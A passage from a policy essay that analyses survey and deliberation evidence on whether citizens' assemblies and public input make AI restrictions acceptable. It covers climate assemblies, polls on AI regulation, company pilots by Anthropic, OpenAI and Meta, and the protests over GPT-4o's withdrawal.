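The French assembly was not unusual in recommending restrictions. Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation*, examined 860 climate recommendations from assemblies in ten European countries and one run by the EU. They looked for "sufficiency" policies, which reduce how much people consume and produce instead of only making production cleaner. Examples include advertising bans and limits on new building.

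For eight of the countries, the researchers could compare the assembly's recommendations with the government's official energy and climate plan. Sufficiency policies made up 240 of the assemblies' 596 recommendations (40%) but only 66 of the 812 policies in the government plans (8%). Some of these policies, such as better railways, restrict nobody, so the choice of policy instrument is more informative. Regulation made up 34% of the instruments the assemblies proposed for sufficiency policies, compared with 11% in the government plans.

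On average, 93% of assembly members approved each sufficiency policy, and regulations were among the most popular. A neutral count would give lower figures, because these exclude proposals with less than 50% support, two of the assemblies aimed for consensus, and the French assembly voted on proposals in blocks.

Lage and colleagues conclude that a lack of legitimacy isn't the main reason governments avoid such policies. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that citizens who have studied a problem for several weekends are often willing to recommend strict rules. The researchers acknowledge that members may come to differ from the public as they deliberate. Members also don't have to run for re-election, face less lobbying and may overlook side effects that would worry a minister. Government plans follow an official template that has chapters on subjects such as energy efficiency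 and renewable energy but none on sufficiency.

Citizens' panels also attach conditions to their support. In *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), panel members supported cutting energy demand by 37% between 2025 and 2050, provided the government showed steady leadership and took responsibility for the change. They valued freedom of choice highly and mostly wanted any necessary new regulation to apply to producers more than to consumers. Elabe found a similar preference in France, where the most popular measures had no direct and immediate effect on individuals. For example, 90% supported a sharp cut in synthetic fertilisers.

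Assemblies' recommendations may matter less than how governments respond to them. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British climate research centre, finds that national climate assemblies have so far had limited influence on policy. But a researcher quoted in Oeko-Institut's *EU citizen assemblies call for more sufficiency in climate action plans* credits the French assembly with the country's ban on some short domestic flights. If assemblies lean towards regulation and governments prefer incentives, governments will often reject the recommendations that restrict people.

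### Who chooses the question

The record is hard to interpret because governments usually decide which issues go to an assembly. They may pick issues on which they can accept either answer. Honouring the result is then easy, and is little evidence of what they would do with harder decisions. They may also turn to the public only when they are already in trouble, as Macron did after the protests. Public reactions to assemblies would then look worse than they would on a typical issue.

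The choice of question can also limit what participants decide. CAST notes that policymakers often set an assembly's format and focus. In France, the organisers divided members into five groups on subjects such as housing and transport, which left the role of nuclear power largely undiscussed. In South Korea, by contrast, the question was entirely about nuclear power. Stockholm is a partial exception, because opponents of the charge pushed for the referendum. That may be partly why people took the result seriously, since the losing side had little reason to object to a vote it had asked for.

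An AI company or government could shape the question in the same way. It might let an assembly decide how a model should refuse dangerous requests, but decide for itself whether to build the model. People who wanted a say in whether to build it would have some reason to call the process unfair, even if the assembly worked well.

### Lessons for AI restrictions

A government could copy the South Korean approach for some AI rules. It could ask a panel whether a particular data centre should go ahead, or whether a pause should continue for another six months, and promise in advance to follow the answer. A broad request to "make AI safe" would probably end as the French assembly did, with dozens of proposals and a long argument about which ones the government had adopted. Rules on model behaviour are closer to the French case, because they involve many separate judgements about what to refuse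 and whom to exempt.

South Korea and Cambridge also stopped the disputed activity while people deliberated. This kept the decision open, since a panel has less real choice once a reactor is finished or an experiment has begun. The same reasoning would apply to a proposed citizens' assembly on the pace of AI, because a developer could release a more capable model before the assembly reported. But the effects of a pause in AI would be harder to limit. The Korean delay lasted three months and had a known cost, and no foreign competitor could finish the two reactors first. A national pause on training AI models would give developers in other countries time to get ahead.

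The lesson from Stockholm applies least well to AI safety rules, because people don't see the benefit of such rules. A trial could still change minds by showing that a rule is less of a burden than people feared. Suppose the ban on AI-written attack code began as a six-month trial. Marta might find that she can do most of her work with other tools, and mind the ban less. Or she might lose two clients, see no benefit to offset the loss, and oppose the ban more than ever.

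Compute limits apply to developers and data centres, so most people would feel them only indirectly, as with the French fertiliser measure, whereas a refusal by an AI model affects the user directly, as a speed limit affects a driver. If the climate evidence is a guide, the public would find compute limits easier to accept than refusals, whoever wrote the rules. The strongest opposition to compute limits would come from a small number of companies, which could look, as Harvard did, for another authority to make the rules.

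## How many people would count an AI restriction as a loss

A fair process is supposed to help those who lose out from a decision accept it, so its value depends on how many people or companies a rule hurts. If a compute limit upset only a few companies, a citizens' assembly could do little to make it more acceptable, because almost everyone else would already be content. It also matters who loses out, because a company with lobbyists can do more to overturn a rule than a student who dislikes it.

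The relevant surveys are about AI itself, unlike most of the evidence so far. But they measure what people want, and someone who opposes a rule in a poll might still accept it as law.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

The broadest evidence comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. This lets researchers measure how much each feature affects the choice. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or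 internationally.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety (about 56% against 44%). This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features.

The 44% figure isn't the share of people who oppose safety rules. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Leaving those pairs out raises the gap to 12 / 0.57 = 21 points, or about 60.5% against 39.5%. Even then, some people may have chosen the innovation proposal because of who would write it or where it would apply. Others may not have read closely, since 39% failed a demanding attention check.

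The safety proposals also listed no drawbacks, such as delaying a product or making a model refuse requests, so people could choose safety without giving up anything except a proposal to promote innovation.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072) but became significant when the researchers dropped the survey weights, so it is probably small rather than absent. Yet Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI requires regulation, at 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 in India. People can want the state to regulate AI without wanting it to hold AI back. A pause that most British people welcomed might therefore seem like a loss to many more people in China or India.

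Richer and better-educated people also gave less weight to safety. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The safety aim had 8.5 points less influence on the elite group's choices, a large difference given an overall gap of 12 points. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. However, the elite group preferred government rules to company rules more strongly than the other group did.

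People who build AI, whose work the rules would restrict, seem to be even further from the public in their views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI that could have experiences of its own. 66% of the public agreed that governments should regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of AI researchers. Two thirds of the researchers opposed an outright ban, while 41% of the public opposed it and 31% supported it. Views on ordinary AI could differ.

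### Oversight, and whom to trust with it

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) provides a rough share of potential opponents in the United States. In March and April 2025, a survey for the research institute RAND asked 2,000 American adults how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. The remaining 22%, who chose 5 or lower, are the potential opponents.

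Those 22% are not all opponents, because someone who chooses 5 may not care either way. But the share who oppose a restriction could be higher than 22%, since monitoring alone doesn't stop anybody from doing anything. Marta, the security tester, might give oversight a 10 and still oppose the ban on AI-written attack code.

Americans agreed much less about who should be in charge. When Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat this answer as no opinion, though some people may have meant they trusted nobody on the list. Among those who chose a type of organisation, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership.

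That is surprising, because 72% of the same people rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10, and the same share were equally concerned about Chinese leadership. The more concerned people were about China, the more likely they were to choose the US government or private firms. Those who put more weight on monitoring leaned towards a multinational partnership. An international compute limit could therefore lose the support of some people who favor the limit itself but distrust the body that sets it.

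Distrust of politicians was still high in September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre, in which 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well. The Irish and South Korean experiments found that citizens' forums helped most with people who distrust politicians or elites, so the United States may be a promising place for an assembly on AI. But Americans might prefer experts to ordinary citizens. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

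### Support before anyone mentions a cost

Few Americans say they want less AI regulation when pollsters ask in general terms. Labow and Navigator Research found this in autumn 2025, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found much the same in early 2026.

| Poll | Wants more restraint | Wants less |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 65%: government has regulated AI too little | 8%: too much |
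| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64%: AI is developing too fast | 8%: too slowly |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 66%: want more regulation | 12%: want less |

On these figures, only about one American in ten would count stricter rules as a loss. But "more regulation" could mean labeling AI-generated pictures or halting all training, and people who support labels may strongly oppose a halt.

People also agree easily with general statements. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 71% of Americans surveyed in 2023 agreed that they supported government regulation that slows down AI development, but only 49% thought AI was developing too fast. At least 22% therefore supported slowing AI development without saying it was too fast. Some may have wanted a slowdown as a precaution, and others may have agreed with whatever statement the survey offered. The same survey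 found 69% support for a six-month pause, but the question included the arguments in favour of one.

### Falling behind China

American pollsters most often mention losing ground to China as the drawback of restricting AI. Respondents usually still favor restraint when they hear this, though the margin depends on the wording.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters chose developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters that stated the risk of falling behind more directly. A majority still preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than other voters, but more of them wanted the rules than didn't.

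In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk.

The wording probably explains part of the difference. "Careful" development sounds sensible to almost anyone, and "stricter rules" wouldn't necessarily slow American companies. The Politico question was about accepting the slowdown itself, so it is the closest of the three to a question about a deployment pause or a tight compute limit. Its results suggest that far more people could count such a measure as a loss than the 8% to 12% who want less regulation in general. The polls also used different samples at different times, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording.

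Polls that ask people to rate several goals separately make the conflict look milder, because respondents don't have to give up one goal for another. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% of people in the AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be a very important goal for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

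People who oppose a pause because of China may think it endangers their country even if they would lose nothing personally. An assembly could show them that the government had considered the danger, but it couldn't stop Chinese companies from training new models.

None of these questions mentioned a refused request, a higher subscription price or a delayed medicine. French drivers were much less keen on a lower speed limit than people who never drove, and AI users may react the same way once a rule affects them. Marta could sincerely tell a pollster in January that she wants stricter rules, then become a decision loser in June when she learns what the rule forbids.

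### How the alternative changes the number of losers

Whether people count a rule as a loss also depends on what they compare it with. The AI Policy Institute, a group that studies and polls on AI policy, tested this in June 2026 by polling 1,007 likely American voters on the same measures against different alternatives (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
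|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A ban on local data centres would disappoint 21% of voters if the alternative were data centres without AI rules, but 47% if the alternative were data centres with guardrails. A government that proposes a strict compute limit could therefore lead more people to see it as a loss just by telling them that a milder option exists, as any good citizens' assembly would.

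These results also suggest that most people who lose from a moderate rule want a stricter one. If the government adopted mandatory standards, 21% would have preferred a ban and 8% no regulation. Assuming the two groups don't overlap, 29% would lose, and about seven in ten of them (21 / 29) would think the rule too weak. An assembly might need to help people who fear AI accept a rule that allows more of it than they want.

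The exact percentages warrant some caution. The sample came from online panels that people choose to join, and the standards in the question explicitly covered biological weapons and loss of human control, which few people would want to leave unregulated. The data-centre guardrails also included job protections such as retraining, so part of their appeal may have been unrelated to safety.

A preference for the middle option appears outside the United States too. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes a survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. On the whole, they wanted governments to restrict how companies develop AI, but only for high-risk systems. Many were ambivalent, so a few days of evidence and argument could change their views in either direction.

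### What a Swiss assembly asked for

In November 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people and received 734 completed questionnaires. Of those who replied, 177 were willing to attend, about 2.5% of the people invited. The organisers then drew members by a weighted lottery to balance age, sex, education and political views, but not opinions on AI.

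In a questionnaire completed before the assembly met, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 12% disagreed. Respondents were much more divided about AI itself, with 37% positive and 31% negative.

After four days, the members produced 20 proposals, few of which would restrict anyone. They asked for a federal AI office, more research funding, public education, support for people who lose their jobs and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, which would burden those providers but not forbid anything. The clearest restriction would let authors refuse to have AI use or modify their work, but it concerns copyright rather than safety. The proposed legislation and independent body to audit ethical compliance could also lead to restrictions, depending on the criteria.

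The members wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They said so in the preamble to their report, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", but didn't turn it into a specific proposal. They didn't ask for a compute limit, a pause or a list of things a model must refuse to do.

Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. People can like a technology and still want strict rules for it, so this change does not show that deliberation made members less restrictive. In the earlier questionnaire, 63% said that AI made life simpler, while 70% wanted strict regulation.

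The format may explain the mild proposals better than the members' opinions do. The organisers asked for separate proposals for society and for policymakers, and the groups that make up society, such as clubs, schools and trade unions, can't ban anything. The organiser was a university AI centre, and its own professor gave expert presentations on each of the first two days. Members rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel pushed, but people don't always notice how the choice of speakers affects them.

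The assembly provides no evidence on whether the wider public would accept a rule based on its proposals. The organisers surveyed the 734 people before the deliberation, so the answers can't be a reaction to it. In a follow-up survey, the organisers could have told half of these people about the assembly and its proposals, then asked everyone how willing they were to accept such a rule.

### A stricter jury in Ireland

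An Irish citizens' jury on AI in healthcare went further. IPPOSI, which brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, convened the 24 jurors from September to December 2024. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that they made 25 recommendations. The main one was to create a statutory regulator that would set and enforce standards for people who use AI in healthcare, handle licensing and impose penalties. The jury also wanted a separate commissioner to hear complaints from the public, and plans to keep patients safe if an AI system fails.

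Licensing is a restriction because it can stop a hospital from using a tool it would otherwise have bought. The jurors' guiding belief, that AI should always work alongside humans and never replace them, could restrict much more if it became law. For example, it could stop a clinic from letting an AI system read scans without a radiologist, even if the system made fewer mistakes.

The jurors did, however, call the use of AI in healthcare a defining opportunity for Ireland, and they wanted the government to lead. The Irish Times mentions no survey of patients, doctors or anyone else the rules would affect, so this case also leaves the second step of the causal chain untested.

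The Irish jury may have been stricter because its subject was narrower. Healthcare already has licences and regulators, so jurors could ask for a familiar kind of rule, while the Swiss members had to cover topics ranging from copyright to loneliness. The two groups also met in different countries, for different lengths of time and under different organisers, and neither had a comparison group that answered the same questions without deliberating.

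There is no good evidence that deliberation makes people more or less restrictive about AI, and evidence from other fields is mixed. Climate assemblies proposed far more regulation than governments did, but the Cambridge board replaced a moratorium with milder rules, and the South Korean panel voted to finish the reactors. The AI groups resemble the American voters who preferred safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. If future assemblies also prefer safeguards, they will mostly disappoint people who wanted AI stopped and companies that wanted no regulation.

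### A small average gain

We can estimate how much an assembly might raise acceptance across a whole population. Suppose that 22% of people oppose a new AI rule, a figure loosely based on the RAND survey. Suppose also that an honoured recommendation raises their acceptance by 0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, as it did in the Irish experiment on basic income. If nobody else's acceptance changes, the average rises by 0.22 × 0.58 = 0.13 points.

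This calculation makes several assumptions:

- People who rated oversight at 5 or lower would oppose the rule, and everyone else would support it.
- Opponents of an AI rule would react as strongly as Irish people who read about an imaginary welfare scheme.
- The government follows the assembly's recommendation, and would otherwise have passed the same rule through parliament alone.
- Opponents find out that the assembly took place.

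The last assumption is optimistic. Several months after the French climate convention published its proposals, only 42% of French people surveyed had heard of it. If the same share of opponents knew about an AI assembly, and the others didn't react, the average gain would fall to 0.13 × 0.42 = 0.05 points.

The result also depends heavily on the number of opponents.

| Share who oppose the rule | Average gain in acceptance (0 to 10) |
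|---|---|
| 8%, as many as say AI is developing too slowly | 0.05 |
| 12%, as many as want less regulation | 0.07 |
| 22%, the RAND figure | 0.13 |
| 50%, an invented even split over a pause | 0.29 |

An assembly can therefore increase acceptance more when a rule is divisive. A government that consults the public only on popular AI rules will see little change in average acceptance, even if consultation works as the theory predicts.

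A small average gain is also hard to detect. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an invented but plausible figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.13 points, researchers would need about 6,000 people in each of two groups, one with an assembly and one without. If they studied only opponents, they would need about 290 in each group, and they could find that many by surveying about 2,600 people in total. A poll of the general public could therefore easily miss an effect that a study of opponents would find.

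### When the losers are organised

Rules usually fail because some people lobby against them, challenge them in court or find ways around them, not because average acceptance is slightly too low. Those people may be a tiny part of the population, so an assembly could be worth its cost even if it raises average acceptance by only 0.13 points.

In a hypothetical country with ten million adults, 22% opposition to a compute limit would mean 2.2 million opponents. If one in a thousand of them cared enough to campaign, there would be 2,200 campaigners. If a fair process persuaded a quarter of those campaigners to stop, 550 fewer people would be writing to ministers and funding lawsuits. That change would be too small to notice in a national average, but a minister might notice receiving fewer letters.

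Supporters of a restriction are unlikely to offset the campaign against it, because few people give AI much priority. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A politician who weakens a safety rule may lose few votes, while the companies and professions that the rule restricts will be watching closely.

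The likely opponents are also well placed to resist. The elite respondents in the seven-country experiment, who cared less about safety, include the kind of people who run companies and advise ministers. AI researchers, who were less keen on regulation than the public was, have skills that regulators need to check whether a developer is following a compute limit.

A fair process may have the least effect on these people. The 0.58-point gain is an average across all the losers in the Irish experiment, most of whom probably had little at stake in an imaginary scheme. If the whole gain came from mild opponents, the 2,200 campaigners would keep campaigning. Marta might be among them, since she has clients to lose and belongs to a profession that can organise. To find out whether an assembly reduces resistance, researchers would have to study people like her separately and record what they do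 after the rule takes effect.

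## Public input into rules for model behaviour

AI companies could study people like Marta more easily than governments can. Their users run into the rules directly, and the companies can see what users do after a refusal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how AI models should behave.

Public input through pilots like these can change how a model behaves, and participants can approve of the new rules, but the rules may still be no more acceptable to users who dislike them and took no part. Marta is one of those users, since nobody asked her about attack code.

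### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. During training, an AI model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle, and Claude learns to favour such responses. Anthropic's employees had selected the principles, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to write an alternative set.

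*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI, because people in earlier trials had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. This requirement made the answers more useful, but it excluded people who had never thought about AI, even though the rules would affect them too.

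Participants saw the invitation "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on a website that used Polis, a tool for collecting and voting on opinions. They voted on short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. But they didn't discuss the statements with each other, so the exercise was closer to a survey than a citizens' assembly.

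Moderators removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agreed with it.

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates favours statements that both groups like. In the raw data, one group had 708 members and the other 386. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and passes.

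The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the result as a kind of majority rule. The scoring does protect a minority large enough to form its own opinion group. There are far too few security testers to form one, so if both groups had favoured a ban on attack code, the formula would not have protected Marta.

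The scoring also makes the pilot a poor test of whether participation helps people accept rules they oppose, because it selects rules that few participants opposed. The process left out statements that divided the groups, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. Huang and colleagues suggest that broad agreement makes people less likely to reject the principles. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how participation would affect people who dislike the principles.

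### What changed in the model

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version emphasised objectivity and access for disabled people more, and it encouraged good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the models' responses were.

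The two models also refused different questions. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model seems to have declined political survey questions more often, so public input didn't make the model consistently stricter or more permissive.

Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained with a constitution follow any specific principle. A company can include principles from the public in a constitution without knowing how much each one affects the model's behaviour.

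The participants' votes show which statements they liked, not whether they approved of the finished constitution or the model. The raters judged the quality of responses, not whether they accepted the rules. Citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Huang and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about principles may still be happy with the results of a fair procedure. But they didn't test this, and they leave the effects on users to later research.

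Anthropic adopted little of the public constitution, though it did add a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from the pilot, when it trained its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it published a new constitution, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution*, which acknowledges feedback from Anthropic staff and external reviewers. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing it.

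Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports that the new constitution also has firmer limits on dangerous behaviour, including a requirement that Claude not "kill or disempower" humanity. Anthropic therefore wrote the rules that matter most for safety without a public process like the one in 2023. It has since held talks with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, which it hopes might inform later versions.

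### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI began its work on public input in 2023 with the Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

A later exercise dealt with an actual set of rules, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't have to read the Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking.

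OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses by how well they followed the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The company used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and checked whether they would bring it closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes and an AI model checked them against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method had missed.

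OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They considered the company's safety policy, changes already under way and risks that participants couldn't see in a single conversation, such as mass manipulation. They adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. One adopted change concerned political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that would have loosened its rules, one to let models write political content tailored to particular audiences and the other to allow erotica. OwnYourAI lists both as deferred, while LLMBase, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI declined the first because of the risk of targeted persuasion and deferred the second.

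These cases were good opportunities to test whether public participation makes restrictive rules more acceptable. People had a say, many of them seem to have wanted a looser rule, and OpenAI kept the stricter one. It could have explained its reasons to those people and asked whether they accepted the decision. It could also have asked users who shared their view but hadn't taken part. But it didn't even check its final proposals with the participants.

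OpenAI announced the exercise before releasing the revised Spec, so it couldn't yet report any change in how its models behaved. It also acknowledged that the process may not seem legitimate enough, because people find its many automated steps harder to interpret. Marta might be less impressed by a rule that an AI model had drafted from strangers' rankings than by one that 100 citizens had argued about for several weekends.

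### The Meta and Stanford forums

Meta ran its forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They used a method called Deliberative Polling, in which a sample of people answer a survey, discuss balanced information in small groups, question experts, and then answer the survey again.

The October 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Democracy Technologies reports that they discussed what principles should guide chatbots when giving advice and interacting with people. A second forum a year later dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. Participants discussed how agents should offer personalised help, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

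In November 2025, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in a forum with 503 people in India and the United States. The main questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports a recurring finding that people are open to many uses of chatbots if they are properly informed. This could help a company decide what to allow. But the finding describes when people will accept a product, and someone who accepts a chatbot with clear labels may still resent one that refuses their request.

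The forums' main questions were about what AI should do, so outsiders had no finished restriction to accept or reject. Landemore describes the forums on generative AI as one-off pilots that measured sentiment, and she wants Meta to replace them with a permanent institution.

Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, expects more from participation. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), he imagines a public that recognises AI's trade-offs and perhaps embraces them because it helped shape the design. His evidence includes Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after it introduced new digital tools for participation. But trusting a government is different from accepting a restriction, and much else changed in Taiwan in those six years.

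| Pilot | Did the model behave differently? | Did participants approve? | Did outsiders accept a rule they disliked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, with less bias and some different refusals | They voted for individual statements | Not tested |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not yet known when OpenAI announced the results | They mostly preferred the responses the Spec favoured, but did not review the final proposals | Not tested |
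| Meta and Stanford, 2023 to 2025 | Unclear | They gave opinions on principles and uses | No known test |

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year, and some users came to regard it as a friend. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

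OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, but withdrawing a product is different from imposing a safety rule. An example closer to a safety rule came between the two withdrawals, in September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model if a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Some of the protest was about this restriction.

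In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Lai also looked at whether people who complained about losing their choice of model were more likely to use the language of rights, consent and fair treatment.

Among users' posts about losing an OpenAI model, about 52% of those that complained about choice in words like "forced" or "imposed" also complained about rights, compared with 15% of those that complained about choice less strongly or not at all. Words of grief and betrayal showed no such pattern. This suggests that some users objected to how OpenAI had acted, and not only to losing the model.

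The evidence is thin, however. Only 31 posts used the strongest language, so the 52% represents 16 posts. Both measures also come from the same text, and someone writing about their rights may choose a word like "forced". Lai treats the result as an association and doesn't claim that the loss of choice caused the protest.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, 27,560 of which made a specific demand.

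| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain, respond or take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop interfering with the model's behaviour, for example by switching models | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Make replacements and transitions fairer | 12% |

Posts could make more than one demand, so the shares add up to more than 100%. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it identified demands. Still, the protesters seem to have cared about the process as well as the outcome.

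Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, even though OpenAI had given users more warning than in August. Users learned what OpenAI had decided but had no chance to influence it. The peak doesn't prove that the warning was useless, because the second withdrawal was permanent and the protesters had by then been organising for six months.

The protest may also have had little to do with procedure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that it was grief over losing something people were attached to. If so, a consultation might have achieved little, since people who think they are losing a friend may not care whether the public had a say in the decision. Wu's results are consistent with both explanations. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 29% mentioned users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision.

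Neither study can show how ordinary users reacted. People who accepted the change had little reason to post under a protest hashtag. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, while ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Landemore. That is about seven accounts per million users, though many of them may never have cared about GPT-4o.

The episodes show that a company can provoke organised protest when it takes away something people value without asking them, but not whether asking would have prevented the protest. To find that out, we would need to compare these users with a similar group who lost the same model after a real consultation. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 isn't evidence either way, because it gave the protesters what they wanted.

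### Who keeps the final say

The main objection to the pilots is that companies choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. OpenAI selected the prompts, and its participants judged each behaviour separately, so they could, for example, favour erotica for adults without having to consider how to keep it from children. In Anthropic's pilot, moderators removed a statement that AI should be off limits to people with criminal records. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out decisions about how AI companies are run.

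None of the three pilots gave the public a binding vote, though Facebook once gave its users one under certain conditions. Rose writes that many early efforts to consult people on AI were seen as "nice to have" and kept apart from the decisions that mattered. He suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from public input to public oversight.

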